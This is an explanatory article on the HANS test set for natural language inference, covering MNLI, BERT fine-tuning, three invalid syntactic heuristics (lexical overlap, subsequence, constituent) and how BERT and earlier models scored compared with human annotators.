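# Lexical overlap and syntactic heuristics in fine-tuned natural language inference models

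## Natural language inference and the models trained for it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". After training for the task, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, classifies about 84% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Yet *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that it answered "entailment" for almost every pair with the same structure as the actor and judge example. All the words of the second sentence occur in the first, so a model that considered only shared words and ignored their order would make the same mistake.

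The first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. A model has to choose among three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it settles the matter neither way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give one example of each from MNLI, the dataset behind most of the work on this problem:

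| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The pair about the actor and the judge is harder to label. The actor might also have paid the judge on another occasion, which would make the label neutral, but most readers would take the premise to suggest otherwise and might choose contradiction. Either label works here, since both count as "non-entailment".

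NLI became a standard test of language understanding because it requires little else. An NLI model only has to output a label. A translation system also has to produce a sentence in another language, so a low score could come from poor understanding or poor production. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that the only hard part of NLI is representing the sentences' meaning thoroughly, including quantifiers, tense, belief and syntactic ambiguity. If that were true, a high score would be good evidence of understanding.

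### The MNLI dataset

Williams and colleagues built MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference, also written MultiNLI) to improve on an earlier dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose premises were all image captions. They took their premises from ten sources of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. They had 387 crowd workers write hypotheses for these premises.

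Each worker saw a premise and three empty text fields. The instructions for non-fiction asked for one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect", using only the premise and what the worker knew about the world. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples for that premise. This procedure has the advantage of producing the three labels in equal numbers, but it also means that paid workers wrote every hypothesis in MNLI to fit a given label. A worker who wants a false sentence can quickly get one by adding "not" to the premise, and few would think to swap the subject and the object instead.

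Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each development and test pair, and took the majority of the five votes. The majority agreed with the original writer's label for 92.6% of these pairs, and for 1.8% no label got three votes. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, and poor labelling is unlikely to explain the mistakes that models make. The training pairs have only the original writer's label.

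The corpus holds about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training set. The "matched" development and test sets use those five genres, and the "mismatched" sets use the other five, so that researchers can measure how well a model handles genres absent from its training data.

### BERT, fine-tuning and the seed

BERT is a Transformer, a neural network in which attention connects each word of the input to every other word, before and after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes of the model. Most research on HANS, the test set with which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen exposed the mistake above, uses the smaller one, which has 12 layers and 110 million weights, the numbers adjusted in training.

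Pretraining set those weights to useful values before the model was trained on any NLI data. Devlin and colleagues trained the network on two tasks, using 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the first, they picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanked out most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context. In the second, they trained it on pairs of passages to predict whether the second passage followed the first in the source, which it did half the time. Neither task trained the network to judge whether one sentence implies another.

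Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model such as BERT further on labelled examples of one task, in this case natural language inference. The premise and hypothesis enter the network as a single sequence, with a special marker in front and another between them. Each token is represented by the sum of three vectors (lists of numbers), one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence and one for the sentence it belongs to. BERT therefore receives the information it would need to tell "the actor paid the judge" from "the judge paid the actor", which a model that ignores word order cannot do.

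A small classifier on top of BERT takes the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for the opening marker. To score each of the three labels, it multiplies these numbers by that label's 768 weights and adds the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials. The classifier's 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights are the only new ones, but fine-tuning changes all 110 million weights in the model. After each batch of 32 pairs, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which for a single pair is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Devlin and colleagues went through the training set three times, which for MNLI comes to about 37,000 updates. The smaller BERT model then scored 84.6% on the matched test set, against 82.1% for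 OpenAI's GPT, the best earlier system in their comparison.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, not on whether it used the grammar or the shared words to predict "entailment".

Fine-tuning also involves chance, because the 2,304 classifier weights start at random values and the training pairs come in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so two runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained BERT and use the same data but end with somewhat different weights. Devlin and colleagues had found the larger BERT unstable on small datasets, so they ran several seeds and kept the run that did best on development data. The seed had little effect on MNLI accuracy in the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, which all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched development set, but the same runs' scores on HANS varied widely.

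### What an ordinary test set can measure

Researchers usually evaluate such a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test pairs are new to the model, but they come from the same process as the training pairs, so researchers call this in-distribution testing. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from a different process, such as sentences a linguist wrote to isolate one point of grammar.

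In-distribution testing can miss a model's reliance on invalid rules. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with the word "not". Crowd workers often negate the premise to write a contradiction and seldom use "not" to write an entailment, so "not" in a hypothesis is a good predictor of contradiction. But a hypothesis containing "not" can also be entailed, as "the man is not sleeping" is by "the man is awake". A random split puts examples with the same worker habits in both the training and test sets, so a model that learns to associate "not" with contradiction will also score well on the test set by doing so.

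The same is true of any correct rule and shortcut. If the two give different answers on one sentence pair in a hundred, their accuracies on a large test set can differ by at most one percentage point, which is less than the spread McCoy, Min and Linzen got from changing the random seed. A test score can show that a model has learned a rule that usually works, but checking whether it is the correct rule requires pairs on which the two disagree. If the data contain hardly any such pairs, researchers have to write them.

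The mismatched test set takes its premises from unfamiliar genres, but its hypotheses still come from crowd workers answering the same sort of prompt, so it does not remove the clues left by their writing habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The classifier scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

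Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong, and scored three full NLI models on each group. On the matched set, the best model labeled 87.6% of the first group correctly and 64.1% of the second. The gap suggests that a good part of the overall score came from clues in the hypothesis. But 64.1% is still well above chance, so the models must have been using some information from the premise too.

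Relying on the word "not" is arguably not a fault in a model, since the model has fitted the data it was given. Linzen largely agrees, because a model has access only to the patterns in a dataset, not to its designers' intentions. The criticism is of what people infer from the score. Linzen wanted models to be tested on controlled sets as well, written by experts so that shortcuts fail, and wanted nobody to fine-tune on those sets.

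### Evidence on word order and overlap before HANS

By 2018 several groups suspected that NLI models relied on word overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. This share is 1 in the example of the actor and the judge.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, lowered the overlap by appending "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. This leaves the meaning and the correct label unchanged, but the accuracy of all six models fell, by 10 to 27 points on the matched pairs. In five of the six, the share of errors in which the model wrongly answered "neutral" rose from little more than a third to about three quarters or more, as one would expect if the models treated low overlap as evidence against entailment. The added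 phrase also makes the hypothesis longer, however, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that neutral hypotheses tend to be long (more so in SNLI than in MNLI), so overlap may not account for the whole drop. Human annotators agreed with the original labels 91% of the time.

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested InferSent, a recurrent network that scored 84.8% on SNLI, on sentence pairs that contain the same words in a different order. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". On a set made up half of such reversals and half of plain repetitions, InferSent scored 50.4%, because it labelled most of the reversals as entailment. The researchers traced this to the training data. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap, only 8.5% were contradictions, compared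 with a third in the whole corpus. When they added 40,000 comparative sentence pairs to the training set and retrained the network from scratch, it got over 99% of unseen comparisons right with no loss of accuracy on SNLI, which showed that the architecture could represent the distinction.

The direct forerunner of HANS was a two-page pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018). It tested models on pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. For example, "The Knights believed the story was awful" does not entail "The Knights believed the story". McCoy and Linzen took the vocabulary from MNLI so that unfamiliar words could not explain the errors, and kept the 88 pairs that human annotators judged sensible and not entailed. Five recurrent networks with MNLI accuracies of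 61% to 75% got between 3% and 24% of these pairs right, where chance is 50%. Even these successes were suspect, because most had an irrelevant negation word in the premise. Without the negation words, no model got more than 3% right.

The test was narrow, with 88 sentence pairs built around four verbs (*heard*, *believed*, *felt* and *claimed*). All five networks also processed sentences one word at a time, which might by itself favour relying on contiguous strings of words. McCoy and Linzen therefore planned to test other kinds of model on a larger set, with more constructions and with pairs that target lexical overlap in general.

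## The three heuristics and the HANS test set

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is the larger test set that grew out of this pilot study. McCoy and colleagues built it around three heuristics that often give the right label but are not valid rules of inference. All three predict entailment when the premise contains the hypothesis in some form. One requires only that the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, another that they appear there as an unbroken string, and the third that they form a complete grammatical phrase in the premise.

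McCoy and colleagues chose these levels to suit the kinds of NLI model then in use. A bag-of-words model has no information about word order, so lexical overlap is an obvious rule for it to learn. Recurrent networks like those in the pilot might favour contiguous strings. For models that combine words phrase by phrase along a parse tree, a rule about whole phrases seemed the most likely.

### The heuristics as conditions on a sentence pair

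Let the premise consist of the words p₁ … pₘ and the hypothesis of the words h₁ … hₙ, ignoring capitalization and the final full stop. Each heuristic predicts entailment for every pair that meets its condition and makes no prediction about other pairs. In the examples below, the premise comes before the arrow and the hypothesis after it.

| Heuristic | Condition for predicting entailment | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
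|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Every hⱼ equals some pᵢ | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | For some k, hⱼ = pₖ₊ⱼ for every j from 1 to n | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The words under one node of the premise's parse tree are exactly h₁ … hₙ, in that order | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

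The lexical overlap condition compares two sets of words, so their order does not matter. The subsequence condition requires the hypothesis to be one unbroken stretch of the premise. (Computer scientists often let a "subsequence" skip words, but here it may not.)

The constituent condition depends on grammar. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, those into smaller phrases, and so on down to single words. Each branching point is a node, and all the words below a node together form a constituent. Brackets can show the same division:

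] danced]

Here "the lawyer" and "near the lawyer" are constituents because each has its own pair of brackets. "The lawyer danced" is not a constituent because no pair of brackets encloses exactly those three words. In "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted", "the judges shouted" is a constituent because it is a complete clause with its own node in the parse tree.

The three conditions are nested. Every constituent is a subsequence because its words are adjacent in the sentence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap because all its words occur in the premise. The reverse is not true in either case. "The lawyer danced" is a subsequence of the sentence about the senator but not a constituent. "The senator danced" uses only words from that sentence but skips the middle, so it is a case of lexical overlap but not a subsequence.

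A model relying on lexical overlap will therefore also make the mistakes of the other two heuristics. A model relying only on the constituent heuristic would misjudge "If the actor slept", but the heuristic would not cause it to misjudge the example about the doctors and the lawyer. To distinguish these models, a test needs pairs that meet the broader condition but not the narrower one.

### From templates to 30,000 pairs

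For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues chose five constructions in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five in which it does not. These 30 constructions are called subcases. For each subcase, they wrote templates, or sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words, and a program filled the slots to produce 1,000 pairs. HANS therefore has 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them entailment and half non-entailment.

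One subcase of the subsequence heuristic puts a prepositional phrase inside the subject. Its template is:

- Premise: The N₁ P the N₂ V.
- Hypothesis: The N₂ V.

N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. If the program fills the slots with "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned", the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis is "The scientist resigned". The phrase "near the scientist" only describes where the managers were, so the scientist may or may not have resigned. The label is therefore non-entailment, as it would be if the program picked "lawyer", "by" (meaning "next to"), "actor" and "ran".

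The template fixes the grammar as well as the label. The premise ends with "near the scientist resigned", so the hypothesis, "the scientist resigned", is an unbroken stretch of it. But "the scientist" belongs to the subject and "resigned" is the verb of the whole sentence, so the two do not form a constituent. McCoy and colleagues made sure throughout that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap section is a subsequence or constituent of its premise, and that no hypothesis in the subsequence section is a constituent. The two narrower heuristics therefore cannot explain a model's failures on the lexical overlap pairs.

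Most subcases have several versions of their template, for example one with a relative clause attached to the subject and another with it attached to the object. McCoy and colleagues arrived at 114 categories by counting these versions separately, along with the words some of them depend on (such as "believed" or "thought").

Templates also saved them from checking every pair by hand. For the pilot, McCoy and Linzen had generated 200 pairs and had annotators check them, which left 88. At that rate, getting 30,000 pairs would have meant generating and checking about 68,000.

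### Controls on vocabulary and verbs

A template can easily produce a pair that a model could label correctly without comparing the two sentences. McCoy and colleagues give the example of "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student". A model could reject this hypothesis just because books do not read, so a correct answer would not show whether the model had used the word order of the premise.

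To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), which used similar sentences to test whether a network's vector for a sentence records who did what to whom. Ettinger and colleagues used only nouns for people and verbs that could take any of those nouns as arguments. For example, "the professor helped the student" and "the student helped the professor" are both plausible. Where a template needed other words, McCoy and colleagues added them by hand and checked that the results were plausible.

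The passive subcases also need verbs whose past tense and past participle are the same. For example, the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" is paired with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers", and both use "helped". The verb "see" would not work, because the premise would use "seen" and the hypothesis would need "saw", which is not in the premise.

As another control, McCoy and colleagues used a verb only if it appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern that the template required. For example, a model must have learned that "believed" can take a whole clause as its complement to see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". If its training data contained only phrases like "I believed the man", an error would show a gap in its vocabulary, not necessarily reliance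 on the heuristic.

These controls do not make the sentences natural. "The tourists by the actor recommended the authors" is grammatical and describes a possible event, but few people would write it. HANS sentences are also mostly short and always about the same small set of professionals, unlike the phone calls and travel guides in MNLI. A model might make some errors because the style is unfamiliar.

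### Two labels instead of three

HANS merges neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because it is often unclear which of the two applies, as with the actor and the judge. A model fine-tuned on MNLI still produces probabilities for all three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted it as non-entailment if it was neutral or contradiction.

Another way to convert the three labels into two is to add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, then compare the sum with the probability of entailment. Suppose a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction. Choosing the most probable of the three labels gives entailment, while adding the two probabilities gives non-entailment, with 60%. The choice of method made little difference in practice, since the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to a single label.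 Training the models on MNLI with neutral and contradiction already merged also gave similar results.

The labels still involve some judgement. HANS treats "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing "The actor slept". That is the usual reading, but the event in a "before" clause does not always happen. For example, "She caught the vase before it broke" does not entail that the vase broke.

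### The fifteen subcases in which the heuristics fail

The table gives one pair for each non-entailment subcase, with the knowledge a reader needs in order to reject the hypothesis.

| Heuristic | Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | In an active sentence the subject comes before the verb and the object after it |
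| Lexical overlap | Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | The doctors are the object of "saw"; the manager only helps to locate the judge |
| Lexical overlap | Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | The banker is the object of both verbs |
| Lexical overlap | Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | "And" joins two objects of the same verb |
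| Lexical overlap | Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | The subject of a passive verb undergoes the action |
| Subsequence | NP/S | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | "Heard" can take a clause as its complement |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | The subject of "shouted" is "the managers", not the nearest noun |
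| Subsequence | Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | The relative clause ends before "saw" |
| Subsequence | MV/RR | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | "Paid" can be a passive participle describing the senators |
| Subsequence | NP/Z | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | "Presented" can occur without an object |
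| Constituent | Embedded under preposition | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | "Unless" introduces a condition, not a fact |
| Constituent | Outside embedded clause | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | The main clause holds only under that condition |
| Constituent | Embedded under verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | People can say things that are false |
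| Constituent | Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | "Or" commits the speaker to neither part alone |
| Constituent | Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | "Probably" leaves room for the opposite |

The lexical overlap pairs mostly test whether a model can distinguish a verb's subject from its object. The subsequence pairs test whether it can identify phrase boundaries. In both groups, a correct parse of the premise would provide most of the information needed to classify the pair, because the hypothesis assigns a noun a role it does not have in the premise.

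Labeling the constituent pairs correctly requires knowing what particular words imply, as well as parsing the sentences. "The lawyer saw the banker" is a clause of the premise about the tourists, with the same subject and object, but the premise does not entail it because the verb is "said". McCoy and colleagues note that all the constituent subcases depend in this way on what particular words imply. For instance, "He knows it is raining" entails that it is raining, while "He believes it is raining" does not. A model that parsed every sentence correctly could therefore still fail here if it had not learned how "unless" or "probably" affects the clause beside it.

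### The garden-path subcases

NP/S, NP/Z and MV/RR are psycholinguistic names for types of garden-path sentence. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, describe garden-path sentences as grammatical sentences whose most likely initial reading conflicts with the structure of the whole. In "The old man the boat", for example, most readers take "man" for a noun until the rest of the sentence shows that it is a verb.

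NP/S stands for "noun phrase or sentence", the two kinds of complement that a verb like "heard" can take. After "The managers heard the secretary", a reader will probably assume that the managers heard the secretary's voice. If the next word is "resigned", they heard news about the secretary instead. The two readings can differ greatly. In McCoy and Linzen's example, "Alice believes Mary is lying", the subsequence "Alice believes Mary" means nearly the opposite of the full sentence.

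In an NP/Z ambiguity, a verb could take either a noun phrase or no complement (zero). Readers of "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" tend to take "the doctors" as the object of "presented", but it must be the subject of "arrived", which has no other possible subject.

MV/RR stands for "main verb or reduced relative". "The senators paid in the office" looks like a complete sentence in which the senators pay someone. In "The senators paid in the office danced", the main verb is "danced", and "paid in the office" is a relative clause with "who were" left out, so the senators received the money.

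In all three cases, the HANS hypothesis expresses the reading that people tend to adopt first and then have to give up. Researchers can measure how much this revision slows readers by comparing each sentence with a version that is clear from the start. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, use a dataset in which the clear version adds "that" for NP/S, a comma for NP/Z and "who was" for MV/RR. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word. In MV/RR sentences, they took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the word that settles the structure and the two after it when the sentence was ambiguous than when it was clear. Zhou and colleagues report that MV/RR slows readers most, followed by NP/Z and then NP/S.

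Adding "that" or "who were" to the HANS premises would also interrupt the sequence of words that makes up the hypothesis. For example, "The managers heard that the secretary resigned" does not contain "the managers heard the secretary" as a contiguous sequence. Omitting these words therefore both misleads readers and makes the sentences fit the subsequence heuristic.

A model that accepts the hypothesis may not have been misled in the same way as a human reader. People read from left to right and settle on an interpretation before they reach the word that resolves the ambiguity, while BERT receives the whole sentence at once. The subsequence heuristic also fails on subcases that only place a distracting noun before the verb, such as the example of the scientist who did not shout, but these lack this kind of temporary ambiguity.

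### Why half of the pairs fit the heuristics

The hypothesis does not follow in any of the fifteen subcases above, so a model could get a perfect score on them by always answering "non-entailment". The other half of HANS consists of pairs with the same complete overlap in which the hypothesis does follow.

Many of the entailment pairs in HANS closely resemble non-entailment pairs. "Because the banker ran" entails that the banker ran, whereas "unless the senators ran" does not entail that the senators did. The same contrast holds between "remembered that" and "said that", "and" and "or", and "certainly" and "probably". Passive premises also occur in both halves of the test set. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". A model that replaced the overlap heuristic with a rule such as "reject every hypothesis whose premise is passive"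 would fail on the pairs where the hypothesis follows.

The balance also separates reliance on a heuristic from general weakness. Suppose a model follows the lexical overlap heuristic on a share q of the pairs and labels the remaining pairs with accuracy a, whichever label is correct. The heuristic is always right on entailment pairs and always wrong on non-entailment pairs, so the two accuracies are:

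- Entailment: q + (1 − q)a
- Non-entailment: (1 − q)a

The difference between a model's accuracy on entailment pairs and its accuracy on non-entailment pairs is q, the share of pairs on which it follows the heuristic. A model that follows the heuristic on 60% of pairs and gets 90% of the rest right would score 96% on entailment and 36% on non-entailment, or 66% overall. A model that doesn't use the heuristic but has a poor grasp of English might also score 66% overall, with about 66% on each half. Similarly, a model that guesses at random and a model that always follows the heuristic both score 50% overall, but the second scores 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment.

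The difference is only a rough estimate of q, because models may be more accurate on one label than the other when they are not using the heuristic. For instance, merging neutral and contradiction into one label favours non-entailment. A model that picked at random among MNLI's three labels would get a third of the entailment pairs right and two thirds of the non-entailment pairs. A very low score on non-entailment is therefore even harder to attribute to guessing than the 50% baseline suggests.

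HANS alone cannot distinguish a model that relies on overlap from one that answers "entailment" to everything, because every HANS pair has complete overlap. The ordinary MNLI test set can, because a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 35% there. For a model that does well on MNLI, the most informative figure is its accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs, read alongside its accuracy on the entailment pairs.

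## How BERT and three earlier models scored, and what the scores show

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three were older models, each chosen to match one of the heuristics. The fourth was BERT, then among the best models for MNLI.

Decomposable Attention (DA) is a bag-of-words model, so it has no information about word order. It aligns each word of one sentence with similar words in the other and bases its label on the sum of these comparisons. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) is a recurrent network that processes each sentence in both directions. SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases along a parse tree supplied with its input. MNLI comes with parse trees, and for HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote tree templates based on the output of the parser that had produced the MNLI trees.

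The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the mean of the six HANS scores, which equals the overall accuracy because the six parts of HANS are the same size.

| Model | MNLI | Entailment: lexical overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
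| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The MNLI accuracies agree with those in earlier work, so faulty training is unlikely to explain the HANS scores.

BERT averaged 97% on the entailment pairs and 12% on the non-entailment pairs. Its overall score of 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing would get about 7,500 of the 15,000 non-entailment pairs right, and BERT got only about 1,800. By the estimate in the previous section, BERT followed the heuristics on roughly 85% of pairs, which is the difference between its two scores. To reach 12% on non-entailment, it would then have to label about 82% of the remaining non-entailment pairs correctly, which is close to its accuracy on MNLI.

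A better MNLI score did not always mean a better HANS score. SPINN had the lowest MNLI accuracy but did better than DA and ESIM on all three groups of non-entailment pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that SPINN's parse trees helped. The hypotheses in the subsequence section are never constituents of the premise, so they do not form a unit in SPINN's input, though they might in a word-by-word model. SPINN was also the least accurate of the four models on the constituent pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, which is consistent with a weaker tendency to treat every constituent as entailed.

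DA could not have done well on some of these pairs because it does not receive word order. "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" contain the same words, so DA cannot distinguish this pair from a sentence paired with itself and has to give both pairs the same label. ESIM does receive word order but scored no better than DA on the lexical overlap pairs, so access to word order was not enough to do well on them.

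BERT did best on those pairs, but its score of 16% is still far below chance. Its advantage could come from its architecture or from pretraining on far more text than the other models had, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

### Results by subcase

BERT's accuracy varied widely between subcases. Nine non-entailment subcases have a close entailment counterpart, so we can see whether BERT distinguished between the two. The table gives its accuracy in percent on each subcase in these pairs.

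| Construction | Accuracy where the hypothesis follows | Accuracy where it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 100 | 25 |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 99 | 18 |
| Conjunction of two nouns (lexical overlap) | 77 | 39 |
| Passive | 100 | 0 |
| Clause after a word like "because" or "if" | 100 | 50 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 100 | 0 |
| Clause under a verb like "remembered" or "said" | 99 | 22 |
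| Clause joined by "and" or "or" | 100 | 1 |
| Sentence with "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 8 |

Subject-object swap has no such counterpart, and BERT scored 0% on it. On the five subsequence subcases, its scores ranged from 0% (MV/RR) to 10% (NP/Z).

BERT accepted practically all 1,000 hypotheses that correctly turned a passive premise into an active sentence, but it also accepted practically all 1,000 that reversed who did what.

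BERT's 39% score on conjunctions overstates how well it distinguished hypotheses that follow from those that don't. It rejected 39% of the hypotheses that don't follow, such as "The presidents saw the tourists" after "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists". But it also rejected 23% of those that do, such as "The secretaries saw the actors" after "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", a difference of only 16 points. With prepositional phrases, BERT rejected 25% of the hypotheses that don't follow and almost none of those that do, so it distinguished the two kinds better there despite the lower score.

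BERT distinguished valid from invalid inferences most clearly on clauses after conditional words. It accepted that "The banker ran" follows from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", but it rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause after "if" or a similar word. It did much worse on the other clause in such sentences. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" implies neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced, and BERT was right about half the time on the first claim but almost never on the second.

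Some of these distinctions require no grammar. DA scored 14% on clauses after conditional words, its best result on any non-entailment subcase. A bag-of-words model can learn to associate a word like "unless" with non-entailment, but it has no comparable cue for a swapped subject and object.

### Whether the test is too hard

A low score might mean only that the sentences are difficult. To check this, McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They chose 20 pairs from each of their 114 categories and collected five judgements on each pair. Every participant labelled 57 HANS pairs and ten control pairs. The hypothesis repeated the premise in five of the controls and negated it in the other five.

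McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who got any control wrong, which left 95 of the 200 participants. Those 95 labelled 76% of the HANS pairs correctly. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with the project each labelled one pair per category and ten controls, and they averaged 97%.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people without training in linguistics. McCoy and colleagues compare their 76% on HANS with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured on MNLI in the same population. Psycholinguists have seen some of this difficulty before. In an experiment by Christianson and colleagues, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. Sentences in the NP/Z subcase can lead readers to make the same mistake.

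But the workers' errors had a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right on 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Difficulty alone would lower accuracy on both kinds of pair, as it did for the workers.

Discarding more than half of the participants could have distorted this comparison, but probably not by removing people who relied on overlap. Someone who accepted a hypothesis whenever all its words occurred in the premise would have passed every control. They would have correctly accepted the repeated sentences, and correctly rejected "The doctor did not see the lawyer" because it contains words that are missing from "The doctor saw the lawyer". The controls mainly removed people who were not paying attention. Those who failed spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each example, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who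 passed.

The balance holds for HANS as a whole but may not hold for every subcase. *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* (Ross and Pavlick, 2019) gives a reason to doubt it for clauses under verbs. HANS treats "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" as leaving open whether the lawyer saw the banker. Ross and Pavlick asked crowd workers to rate the clauses in about 1,500 MNLI sentences of this general type, both as they stood and with the main verb negated, from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). The workers often took the clause to be true even when the verb does not guarantee it. For example, after reading that the GAO, an American government agency, "has indicated" that it was unwilling to compromise, they gave the claim that it was unwilling an average rating of 1.7.

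BERT showed the same tendency more strongly. For verbs such as "think" and "hope", which leave open whether their clause is true, it predicted entailment with near certainty, while people gave a wide range of ratings. Its label agreed with theirs on only 21% of the affirmative sentences. Some of BERT's errors on this HANS subcase may therefore be an exaggerated version of how people interpret such sentences. This does not explain its errors on subject-object swap, which leaves little room for interpretation.

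### Whether the labels or the cut-off lower the scores

To test whether having three MNLI labels had lowered the scores, McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction before training. BERT then scored 4% on the lexical overlap non-entailment pairs, 2% on the subsequence pairs and 20% on the constituent pairs, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% before. It scored at least 98% on each group of entailment pairs. The average on non-entailment fell from 12% to about 9%, so having three labels had not caused the low scores. The drop from 16% to 4% on the lexical overlap pairs may not be due to the merged labels, because that score varies widely with the random seed alone. In McCoy and colleagues' later experiment with 100 runs, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

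A very low score on non-entailment shows that a model's final answers are wrong, but its probabilities may still distinguish non-entailment from entailment. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 99% when the hypothesis follows and 95% when it does not. It would score 0% on non-entailment with the usual cut-off of 50%, although a cut-off of 97% would separate the two kinds perfectly.

A general preference for one label can substantially affect other models' accuracy. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a language model with 530 billion weights that labelled HANS pairs without fine-tuning, using a few solved examples in its prompt. Its accuracy was 70.2% with two examples. More examples and a different cut-off raised this to 78.6%, partly by correcting the model's preference for one label.

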